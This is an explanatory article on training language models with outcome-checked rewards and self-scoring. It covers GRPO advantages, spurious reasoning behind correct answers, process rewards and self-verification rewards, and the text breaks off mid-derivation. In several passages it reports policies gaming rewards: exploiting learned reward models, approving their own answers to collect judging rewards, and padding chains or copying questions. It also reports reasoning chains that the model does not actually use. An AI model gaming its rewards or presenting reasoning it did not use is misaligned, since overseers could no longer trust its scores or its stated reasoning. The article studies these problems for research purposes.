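# Language models that score their own reasoning as a training signal, and whether judging and reasoning are one capability

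## What does it mean for a model to score its own reasoning?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens and drawing from them. Models get more hard questions right if they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, or chain. Developers also train models on their own chains. The model attempts many problems, another program checks the final answers, and training makes the attempts with correct answers more likely. In self-scoring, the model also judges its own attempts, and its judgement supplements or replaces the program's check.

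Self-scoring is appealing because it needs no answer key. How well the model judges depends partly on whether judging a solution and producing one are a single capability. If they are, every improvement in solving also improves judging without separate training, but the model probably misses the same kinds of errors when judging that it makes when solving. If they are separate, developers have to train judging too, and the model might then catch errors that it still makes.

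### One problem, from sampling to update

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the task is to find how many each person gets. A sound chain of reasoning is 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each.

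The model being trained is called the policy, and it is treated as a probability distribution over all the texts it may write in response to the problem. A rollout is one random sample from that distribution, a complete attempt with a chain and an answer. Because sampling is random, eight rollouts on Beth's cookies will differ. Suppose three contain the sound chain. A fourth also gets 6, but by adding the 4 and the 2. Two more count each batch as one dozen and get 48 / 16 = 3. One divides the 96 cookies by the four batches and gets 24. The last does not convert dozens to cookies and gets 8 / 16, or half a cookie each.

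Training needs a numerical reward for each rollout. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an outcome check, a fixed rule that compares the final answer with a known correct one or, for programs, runs tests. Here the check gives 1 to the four rollouts that end in 6 and 0 to the other four. It doesn't use the chain, so adding 4 and 2 gets the same reward as the sound calculation.

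The common RLVR algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns each reward r into an advantage A by comparing it with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

With four rewards of 1 and four of 0, the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. This calculation divides by the group size to get the variance, as in the formula that *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives for its groups of eight. Dividing by seven instead would give ±0.94; *OR Else* (2026) notes that the convention for the standard deviation affects the estimate. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

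If a share p of the group is right, the formula gives each right rollout an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). If only one rollout in a group of eight is right, it therefore gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because problems on which nearly all rollouts are right, or nearly all are wrong, have a small standard deviation and therefore large advantages. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal.

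The update then applies each rollout's advantage to all its tokens. It raises the probability of every token in the four rollouts that ended in 6, including the pointless "4 + 2", and lowers the probability of every token in the others. A clipping rule limits the size of the step. If the policy gave the token "96" a probability of 0.50 when it generated the rollout and the limit is 20%, raising that probability above 0.60 doesn't improve the objective any further. Then the policy samples new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

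A judge, unlike the outcome check, is a language model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and decides whether the solution is right, usually after writing its own chain of reasoning. It may return a verdict of right or wrong, or a critique that locates the error. Its false positive rate is the share of wrong solutions it accepts. When a model judges its own solution, it is self-scoring. Papers tend to call solving "generation" and judging "verification", but they use "verifier" in two senses. In Chen and colleagues' experiments it means the rule that compares answers, while in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) it means a language model that judges.

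### From trained judges to verifiable rewards

In an early example, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from one model, the solver. They labelled each solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, then trained a second model, the judge, to predict the label. At test time, the solver wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the judge ranked highest. On GSM8K, this helped about as much as making the solver 30 times larger. They kept the two models separate to prevent the solver from overfitting, but noted that one model could in principle do both jobs.

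In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the solver on its own chains instead. In each round, the model writes a chain and an answer for every problem, and the loop fine-tunes the original model on the chains that reach the right answer. The improved model then writes the chains for the next round. For problems the model failed, they gave it the answer as a hint, asked for a chain leading to it, and trained on that chain as if there had been no hint. A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, against 60.0% for the same model trained to answer directly and 73.0% for a model about 30 times larger. They state that the filter assumes chains that lead to correct answers are better than chains that do not. They also show that the loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0. Of the eight attempts at Beth's cookies,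 the loop would keep the four that end in 6 and discard the rest, whereas GRPO also pushes the policy away from the wrong ones.

Discarding wrong attempts wastes data that could train a judge. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) still trained the solver only on correct solutions, but it also trained a judge on pairs of one right and one wrong solution to the same problem. The problem about Beth's cookies would yield up to 16 such pairs. At test time, the judge picked among the solver's candidate solutions. With Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, accuracy in mathematics and programming was 4 to 17 percentage points higher than with earlier methods.

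In all of these systems, an answer key or a set of tests still supplied the labels. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used neither in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Their model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, wrote four responses to each prompt and graded each on a five-point scale. They then trained it towards its highest-graded response and away from its lowest. They hoped that a single model's answering and grading would improve each other. Over three rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a test of general instruction following rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, but its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve.

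For those subjects, the field instead moved towards rewards that involve no judgement. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a relative of the older algorithm PPO that needs less computation. PPO uses a second model, often as large as the policy, to estimate how well a rollout is going; GRPO uses the group average instead. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave RLVR its name and replaced the learned reward model with a checking function. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) credits both papers with the idea, although DeepSeekMath still used a learned reward model for scoring. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rewarded correct final answers and a prescribed format, and put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Its developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit them in large training runs, raising the score without doing the task better. On the 2024 AIME,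 an American school mathematics competition, the model's pass@1 (the probability that a single attempt is correct) rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. By August 2025, most RLVR systems used GRPO, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025).

Self-scoring is returning to a field where researchers can already reward a model by checking its final answer, a reward that is easy to compute and fairly hard to game. Self-scoring has to offer something this check lacks, such as an evaluation of the reasoning steps or a reward on problems without an answer key.

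### Three uses of a self-score

Suppose the policy also judges its eight attempts at Beth's cookies. It accepts the three sound chains and rejects the one that adds 4 and 2. It also accepts both chains that end in 3, because it misreads the problem the same way it did when writing them, and rejects the remaining two. Its false positive rate is two in four, or 50%.

The least invasive use of these verdicts is to choose among finished answers, which leaves the model unchanged. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, distinguishes this use, which takes place when the model answers, from using a judge as a source of reward during training. Half of the eight rollouts are right, compared with three of the five accepted ones, so a user who picks at random from the accepted rollouts gets the right answer 60% of the time instead of 50%. This gain of ten percentage points is an instance of the generation-verification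 gap, which is how much a model's expected performance improves when a judge, often the model itself, filters or reweights its outputs.

Developers can also add the self-score to the reward. Say the outcome check contributes 1 or 0 and an accepting verdict contributes another half point. Or they can make the self-score the whole reward and leave out the check. The same verdicts then have quite different effects on training:

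| Rollouts | Advantage, outcome check only | Advantage, self-score added | Advantage, self-score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound chains ending in 6 | +1.00 | +1.13 | +0.77 |
| One chain adding 4 and 2, ending in 6 | +1.00 | +0.31 | −1.29 |
| Two chains ending in 3 | −1.00 | −0.51 | +0.77 |
| Two chains ending in 24 and in one half | −1.00 | −1.33 | −1.29 |

When the self-score is added to the check, it distinguishes the sound chains from the lucky one, and its mistake about the answer 3 only reduces a penalty. Used alone, it reinforces the answer 3 as strongly as the answer 6, and nothing in the training loop corrects this. A self-score doesn't have to be a judgment. In the theoretical model of *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to its own response.

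None of these uses requires training the model to judge. That training is a separate step, in which the model is rewarded for its verdicts. It matters for the question of whether judging and reasoning are one capability.

### What "one capability" could mean

The claim that solving and judging are one capability is hard to refute when taken loosely, since both involve reading and arithmetic. Three narrower questions are testable: whether models that solve better also judge better, whether training one skill improves the other, and whether the two skills share computation inside the model.

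For the correlation test, researchers measure solving and judging in many models and check whether the models that do well at one also do well at the other. Lu and colleagues found that models that solve more accurately tend to judge more accurately, but do not tend to benefit more from filtering their own answers. However, language models' scores on almost any two tasks are correlated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, computed a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, models released years apart differ at almost any task, so a sample that spans several years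 inflates the correlation. We would therefore expect solving and judging to correlate even if they were unrelated skills. Testing for a correlation among models of similar general ability would be more informative, whether or not one was found.

The transfer test trains a model on one skill and measures the other before and after. Chen and colleagues ran it in mathematics, using GRPO to train models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In one training run, the model is rewarded for a right answer. In the other, it judges one of its own solutions and is rewarded if its verdict agrees with the outcome check. Each direction has to be tested separately, because a result for transfer from solving to judging does not settle whether judging transfers to solving. The test also needs a control for the effect of training with any reward at all. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cites work in which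 random and even incorrect rewards improved some models, including Qwen2.5-Math, about as much as correct ones, and Chen and colleagues trained models from the same Qwen2.5 generation. If solving improves after training on verdicts, a control run that rewards verdicts at random would show whether it improves just as much without accurate rewards.

The shared-computation test compares the parts of the model used for solving and judging. Researchers look for the model's circuit for each task, meaning the components on which its performance depends, and confirm the dependence by ablation, which means switching components off and measuring the damage. If the two circuits coincide, and ablating one skill's circuit ruins the other skill, that is evidence of shared machinery. However, some components are used in many kinds of tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*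 (2023) described simple components that contribute to arbitrary tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined a component shared by several tasks' circuits in Llama-3.2-3B and found that it sends 7.9 times more attention to the marker at the start of the text than to the body of the prompt, which does not seem to be a reasoning skill. The overlap between solving and judging therefore has to exceed the overlap between either of them and an unrelated task. Ablation results can also be ambiguous, because a model that judges a factual answer badly afterward may have lost either the fact or the ability to weigh it. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds a fill-in-the-blank task of pure recall to distinguish the two.

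Passing one of these tests does not imply passing another. Among schoolchildren of all ages, reading and arithmetic scores rise together, yet a month of arithmetic drill does little for reading. Similarly, model size and training data can improve both solving and judging without any transfer between them. Transfer can also occur without a shared reasoning mechanism, such as when training on verdicts only teaches the model to state its final answer in the format the outcome check expects. And two skills can share most of their computation without transfer if training on one changes only the part they do not share, such as the last step that turns an assessment into the word "correct".

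Judging may also depend on solving, but not the reverse. A judge could work by solving the problem itself and comparing its answer with the one it was given. Training a model on verdicts would then also give it practice in solving, while training it on solving would improve its judging only to the extent that it could already compare answers correctly.

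## Why is a correct final answer not enough to pick out good reasoning?

As the example of Beth's cookies showed, an outcome check rewards a lucky chain as much as a sound one.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, argues that spurious reasoning is a rational result of rewarding only the final answer, not a malfunction. A policy that always reaches the right answer earns the maximum reward, even if it recalls or guesses the answer first and then writes a plausible derivation. Xu calls this reward incomplete because it lacks a term for the validity of the reasoning. A policy can therefore be optimal under the reward developers use and still fall short under the one they want, which includes that term.

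Xu also proves that when several options tie for the best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one of them strictly best. Developers can use this to break ties, for example by adding a small bonus for a tidy format or a small penalty for length. But this can also give the wrong chain the higher reward. With a length penalty, "4 + 2 = 6" would score higher than the three-step calculation, because both get the right answer and the first is shorter.

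The check also gives no training signal when all eight attempts at a problem are right, so neither the sound chains of reasoning nor the lucky ones become more likely. If each attempt has a 95% chance of being right, this happens in 66% of groups of eight; at 99%, it happens in 92%.

Such groups become more common as training succeeds. *DAPO* (2025), which presents an open training recipe built on GRPO, reports that the number of problems for which every sampled answer is right keeps growing during a run. The recipe discards these groups, along with those that contain no right answer, and samples other problems until the batch is full. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) found that the share of groups without a signal rose toward one in a simulated run on 6,000 problems. A lucky method that works every time on an easy problem can therefore persist through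 the rest of training.

### How many right answers come from unsound chains?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use three probabilities to relate sound reasoning to correct answers. A chain of reasoning is sound if it is logically accurate and complete. For a given problem, the policy writes a sound chain with probability p. The final answer is correct with probability α if the chain is sound and β if it is not.

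A share pα of all attempts is then sound and right, and a share (1 − p)β is unsound and right. By Bayes' rule, the unsound share of the attempts that pass the check is

unsound share = (1 − p)β / (pα + (1 − p)β)

In the cookie group, three of the eight chains are sound (p = 3/8). All three reach the right answer (α = 1), and so does one of the five unsound chains (β = 1/5). The formula gives 1/4 as the share of right-answer chains that are unsound, which matches the count of one in four.

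Selecting reasoning chains by their final answer works worst on hard problems, where the model has the most to learn. Suppose a sound chain reaches the right answer with probability α = 0.95 and an unsound one with probability β = 0.2. If the policy reasons soundly on 70% of its attempts at a problem (p = 0.7), then 66.5% of attempts are sound and right and 6% are unsound and right, so about 8% of the accepted chains are unsound. On a harder problem with p = 0.2, those figures are 19% and 16%, and about 46% of the accepted chains are unsound. An unsound chain is equally likely to be accepted on either problem, but the harder problem produces more of them.

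The result depends heavily on β, which varies with the kind of question. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that a model is likely to succeed by accident when there are few options, especially if the wrong ones are easy to rule out. A blind guess among four options gives β = 0.25. On the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a blind guess gives β = 0.001. Even at p = 0.2, less than half a percent of accepted chains would then be unsound. Open-ended questions would nearly solve the problem if blind guessing were the only way for unsound reasoning to reach a correct answer.

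Models can also reach a correct answer without deriving it. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained with an outcome check. They made it answer without writing a chain of reasoning and collected its top 64 candidate answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The share was highest, at 83%, for problems on which the model had earlier jumped to the right result with no valid derivation, which they call a Miracle Step. It was 63% for problems with other kinds of unsound chain. Counting a problem if the right answer appears anywhere among 64 candidates is a loose standard, but the model did far better than chance on the AIME, and they consider memorised answers from pretraining a likely cause.

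Their human annotators also found more ordinary ways of reaching a correct answer by luck. In one, a chain simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which happens to be correct. The most common, at 34 of 131 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero.

Human annotation also supports the prediction about hard problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts with doctoral-level mathematics look for the earliest error in solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with a right final answer, the share containing an error was:

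| Problem set | Level | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

The rise also appeared within each model, so it does not come from weaker models having written the solutions to harder problems. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found similar rates in two larger models trained with outcome rewards, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Graduate students in mathematics judged the reasoning sound in 49.6% of 117 right answers to competition problems. Thirteen of those answers were to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and none of the thirteen had sound reasoning.

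These percentages depend on how strictly the annotators judged the solutions. Guo and colleagues reject a solution if any step does not follow from the ones before it, and Zheng and colleagues count missing justifications as errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined how much such errors matter in 237 chains, 24 of which reached the right answer but contained a mistake. In eight, the mistake was in an exploratory branch or the model corrected it before concluding. Seven had errors in side claims, and another seven had numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer.

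A method that works by luck is a much bigger concern for training than a harmless slip, and the high figures above count both. Small models still do badly in recent counts, though. In a blind human audit for *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), 32% of the right answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO had spurious reasoning. Adding a reward for agreement between rollouts reduced this to 18% on the same 100 problems.

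### Why training can still favour sound chains

Of the chains that pass the check, 46% are unsound, down from 80% before it. Passing multiplies the odds that a chain is sound by α/β, which is 4.75 here. If the policy learned to reproduce exactly the mix of chains that passed, and α and β stayed the same, the sound share would rise from 20% to 54% after one round, 85% after two and 96% after three.

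Wen and colleagues prove a version of this for GRPO. In a large group, the mean reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β and the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). Subtracting the mean from the expected reward of each kind of chain and dividing by σ gives the expected advantages:

sound chain: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound chain: −p(α − β) / σ

Whenever α is greater than β, a sound chain gets a positive value on average and an unsound chain gets a negative one. On the hard problem (p = 0.2), the averages are +1.26 for a sound chain and −0.31 for an unsound one. On the easier problem (p = 0.7), they are +0.50 and −1.18. RLVR thus makes sound reasoning more likely on average without inspecting it. The paper also predicts that α will rise and β will fall during training, which would widen the gap between them.

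The theorem concerns the average over all unsound chains, so individual unsound methods can be exceptions. On the hard problem, an unsound chain that ends in the right answer gets +1.36, the same as a sound chain that does. The average for unsound chains is negative only because four in five of them reach a wrong answer and get −0.73. A bad method that almost always works has its own β close to 1, so training reinforces it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this exception and suggest that biases from pretraining could produce it. Varied training problems should help, since a bad method such as adding the first two numbers in the question fails on most word problems. They help less if the model has memorised the answers.

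Xu's argument is compatible with the theorem. As long as unsound chains fail more often than sound ones, the reward pushes the policy toward sound reasoning. But if an unsound method succeeds every time, the reward no longer discourages it, and a policy that uses it can be optimal. Many training recipes also penalise the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Xu notes that, among policies that earn equal reward, this penalty favours the starting model's habits, which presumably include bad ones.

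Experiments are needed to tell which effect dominates. Wen and colleagues were responding to a finding by Yue and colleagues (2025) about pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. A model trained with RLVR has a higher pass@K than its base model (the model before this training) when K is small, but the base model catches up and even overtakes it when K is large enough. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR only makes the model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce.

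Wen and colleagues suspected that the base model's extra successes were lucky. One of their examples is a 2024 AIME problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrongly assumes the rhombus is a square but still gets the correct answer, 480.

The metric CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt as a success only if both the chain of reasoning and the answer are correct. DAPO-Qwen-32B is Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, it stayed clearly ahead of the base model on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not have memorised because they came out after its training data ended. On MATH-500 and AMC23, two easier sets, the advantage was less clear because the base model already solved most problems within a few attempts. On Minerva, which contains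 many physics problems, the trained model did not improve on the base model.

Another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged all these chains. It checked each chain three times, and Wen and colleagues report results for chains with at least one approval, a majority, or all three. Requiring three approvals reduces random errors, but not mistakes the judge makes consistently. Wen and colleagues also checked difficult cases by hand. The case studies focus on flawed solutions by the base model, so they provide less evidence about how often the judge approves flawed chains from the trained one. This matters because Guo and colleagues found that language models used as judges struggle to detect such flaws. The AIME result is good evidence that RLVR improves reasoning, but a human audit of both models would make it stronger.

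Their training run supports both sides. The share of right answers with sound reasoning chains rose from the first steps onward, as the theorem predicts, but slowly. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of its responses still had flawed reasoning, as expected if groups of only right answers provide no signal.

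Training can make a model's answers more accurate without improving its reasoning. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) trained a model on questions that combine images and text. RLVR raised its accuracy, but the share of questions it answered correctly with consistent reasoning stayed the same, so the gain consisted of correct answers that the model's reasoning did not support. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) got opposite results on two tasks. In a scheduling task, training raised the share of problems for which the model could produce the exact sequence of activities behind its answer within 256 attempts from 14% to about 64%. In the other task, finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few training updates and gave only answers.

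### Chains that the model does not use

A model that can drop its chain without losing accuracy was not relying on it. This failure is different from a logical flaw. The chain that adds 4 and 2 is flawed, but the model may have got 6 that way. Another model might remember that the answer is 6 and still write out the correct calculation. Its chain is sound, but the model did not use it. Xu calls both cases "spurious reasoning". A careful reader can find a flaw in the text, but researchers have to change the text and see whether the answer changes to learn whether the model used it.

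Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test whether the answer depends on the chain by cutting the chain short. Their first measure, causal importance, compares the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first k tokens of the chain with the probability that it does so after the whole chain. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions that is zero when the two are equal, and average it over all possible cuts. If the model's answer was already settled before it wrote anything, cutting the chain barely changes the probability and the score is near zero.

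Their second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader can recover the answer from the chain. They delete the answer wherever it appears in the chain and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The chain scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 if not. A chain can leave out steps and still pass, so a low score is a clear sign that the chain is too vague to check.

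When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises with automatic checks, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Some of the chains had become restatements of the task or general plans with no intermediate results. In a further run with Llama-3.2-3B, the chain for futoshiki, a number puzzle, became the prompt's placeholder text, "reasoning process here".

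To test whether the chains helped, Yu and colleagues trained the model again on the same tasks, this time to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained without chains did about as well, averaging 5 percentage points higher in accuracy. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, training with chains was 18 points better.

The theorem of Wen and colleagues also no longer applies when the model's answer does not depend on its chain. The answer is then right equally often after a sound chain and an unsound one, so α = β, both expected advantages are zero, and RLVR does not tend to improve the chains on average.

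This also suggests that outcome rewards should work well on problems the model cannot answer without reasoning. Yu and colleagues' results fit this. Both measures rose reliably on the tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Training on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, also raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. Many of the ReasoningGym tasks involve manipulating grids or strings, and a 3-billion-parameter model can apparently learn shortcuts for some of them. Results from mathematics may therefore overstate how well outcome rewards shape reasoning elsewhere, and results from puzzles may understate it.

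Yu and colleagues tested two remedies, one of which is a little supervised training before RLVR. On eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both been close to zero, they first trained the model to imitate chains written by a stronger model, o3-mini, without training it on the answers. Even two or eight examples helped somewhat. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy also ended higher with more examples, at roughly 50% to 63% versus about 30% with none. This suggests that the model could use good chains on these tasks but rarely produced them by itself, so RLVR had little to reinforce.

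The other remedy needs no expert chains and adds a reward for each chain's causal importance or sufficiency to the outcome reward. Rewarding one generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A policy could game the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its chain, so the chains were also scored with paraphrases of the question removed, and they still showed an improvement. But neither reward measures logical soundness, so a chain that adds 4 and 2 to get 6 could score well on both.

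### Rewarding the steps

A more direct approach is to reward correct steps, using what are called process rewards. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compares these with outcome rewards in a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained with GRPO on GSM8K. Its process reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for chains that are much too long. The paper also tests mixtures of the two rewards.

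| Reward | Accuracy, 1,319 test questions | Valid chains, 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% |
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 60% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% | not reported |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% | not reported |

Rewarding only the steps gave the best accuracy, ten points above the outcome reward. The abstract also reports that it produced more valid steps, but the paper's own figures show that it produced the fewest valid chains, meaning chains that are well formed and contain no contradictions or unsupported jumps. Its chains were also the longest, differing from the reference by about six and a half steps on average. The reward gives credit for each matching calculation, so a policy can score well by writing many plausible steps that do not form an argument. The mixture with 10% outcome reward had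 the most valid chains and nearly the best accuracy.

These differences are tentative. Palandye and colleagues ran each condition once, and on 45 questions, 22% and 40% correspond to about 10 and 18 valid chains. The accuracy gap was measured on many more questions, but another run with a different random seed could change it too. The model is also far smaller than those in most other experiments. Grade-school problems come with reference steps that a program can match, and many harder problems lack them.

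Mang and colleagues obtained a clearer improvement by having a language model grade the whole chain against a rubric written for each problem. The rubric penalises the flaws they had catalogued, including Miracle Steps. In a 4-billion-parameter model, training with this reward reduced Miracle Steps by 71% compared with training on outcomes. On the 2024 AIME, the chance of at least one right answer with a valid chain in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This reward requires a judge and a rubric for every training problem, whereas checking the outcome requires only the answer.

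## How is a model's judgement of its own chain turned into a reward?

A policy that judges its own chains could do without the separate judge and ready-made rubrics that Mang and colleagues use. But it can raise its reward just by grading itself more generously if nothing ties its scores to the truth. Researchers have built rewards from these scores in three main ways: the policy writes a verdict on its solution, expresses a score through the probability of a single token, or writes the criteria for grading a chain. All three tie the score to the outcome check, so they still need an answer key during training.

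### A written verdict

The policy reads the problem x, its own solution y and an instruction to check the solution, and then writes a verdict v, usually after some reasoning. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, give the objective of such training in a general form, which amounts to

J = E[ r_solve(y, y*) + r_judge(v, y, y*) ]

Here y* is the known answer and E is the average over problems, solutions and verdicts. The outcome check supplies r_solve. The judging reward r_judge is typically 1 if the verdict agrees with the outcome check and 0 otherwise.

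*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to solve problems and judge solutions at the same time. An outcome check gives each solution 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 if the answer is not in the prescribed format. The judging prompt contains an explanation of this scale and instructions for the policy to write a critique and give a mark. The policy earns its judging reward by giving the same mark as the outcome check, so judging needs no additional labels.

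That label concerns the answer, not the chain. In the example of Beth's cookies, five of the policy's eight verdicts agree with the outcome check, and the other three earn nothing. In two of those three, the policy accepts the chains that end in 3. In the third, it rejects the chain that adds 4 and 2, although that rejection is the most perceptive verdict of the eight. The critique doesn't affect the reward, which depends only on the final mark.

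A policy can also earn much of this reward without judging its solutions. If 80% of them are right, calling every solution correct earns the judging reward 80% of the time. Pan and colleagues saw this early in training, when their models nearly always approved their own answers and the judging reward rose along with solving accuracy. The models learned to spot their errors only after accuracy gains slowed. Chen and colleagues balance the right and wrong solutions in the judging data, so that approving every solution earns no more than random guessing.

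The main cost is generation. With N problems, k solutions to each and m verdicts on each solution, the policy writes N·k·(1 + m) texts instead of N·k, so even one verdict per solution doubles the number. Liu and colleagues limit this by judging only a sample of the solutions in each update. Pan and colleagues instead have the policy write its solution and verdict in a single pass, with one reward for the whole text:

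| | Verdict agrees with the check | Verdict disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer | 0.25 | 0 |

Their training took 51% to 71% as many GPU hours as Liu and colleagues' method, depending on model size. But the rewards in the table are biased towards approval. If the policy gives its answer a probability q of being right, writing "correct" has an expected reward of q, and writing "incorrect" has an expected reward of 0.5q + 0.25(1 − q). The first is higher whenever q is above one third, so a policy that is 60% sure its answer is wrong still gets a higher expected reward by calling it correct. With a separate judging reward of 1 for a right judgement and 0 for a wrong one, the threshold would be one half.

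Keeping the reward for a correctly flagged error small preserves the incentive to solve problems. If a right answer and a right verdict each earned 1 in a single pass, a policy that always wrote "incorrect" would get exactly 1 per attempt, either for the answer or for the verdict, and solving more problems would not raise its reward.

Sharing one reward also means that a bad verdict counts against a good solution, because both get the same advantage. Pan and colleagues consider this coupling useful because it puts more pressure on the policy to judge well. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) takes the opposite view and computes separate advantages for solving and judging, applying each only to its own tokens. The policy also writes a numerical score instead of a yes or no, and is rewarded for ranking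 better answers above worse ones. This improved a standard measure of ranking quality, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by up to 0.19. Ranking is the more relevant skill for use in GRPO, since advantages depend only on how rollouts compare within a group.

### A score from one token

*LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) avoids the second round of writing. It starts from the same verdict reward but derives mathematically what an optimally trained judge would do.

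Suppose the policy π gives its verdict as one token z, immediately after the solution ends. Training maximises the expected verdict reward r(z) minus a penalty, β_v times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model π_ref. The reference is the model from which training started, and the divergence measures how far the policy has moved away from it. A standard result gives the best policy for this objective:

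π(z|x,y) = π_ref(z|x,y) · exp(r(z)/β_v) / Z

The normalising term Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(z) = β_v log[π(z|x,y) / π_ref(z|x,y)] + β_v log Z

So in an optimal judge, the change in a token's probability reveals the reward for writing it, apart from the term with Z.

That term is the average of exp(r(z)/β_v) over all tokens the reference model might write. Only one token is the right verdict and earns 1, while every other token earns 0. If the reference model gives the rewarded token a probability p, then

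Z = 1 + p(exp(1/β_v) − 1)

Yang and colleagues set β_v to 0.1, which makes the exponential about 22,000, so p must be far below one in 22,000 for Z to stay close to 1. The word "Yes" is too probable, because Qwen2.5-7B gives it a probability of about e^−9.1, or one in 9,000, after a finished solution. Z would then be about 3.4 and the neglected term 0.12, on a scale where a right verdict scores 1. Yang and colleagues instead use a reserved token that normally marks the start of an image and has no function in these tasks. Its probability is about e^−23, or one in ten billion, so Z exceeds 1 by only about two millionths and the term can be neglected.

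Now let the reserved token mean "this solution is correct". Writing it deserves a reward of 1 after a right solution and 0 after a wrong one, which is exactly what the outcome check gives the solution itself. For an optimal judge, therefore,

r_outcome(x,y) ≈ β_v log[π(z|x,y) / π_ref(z|x,y)]

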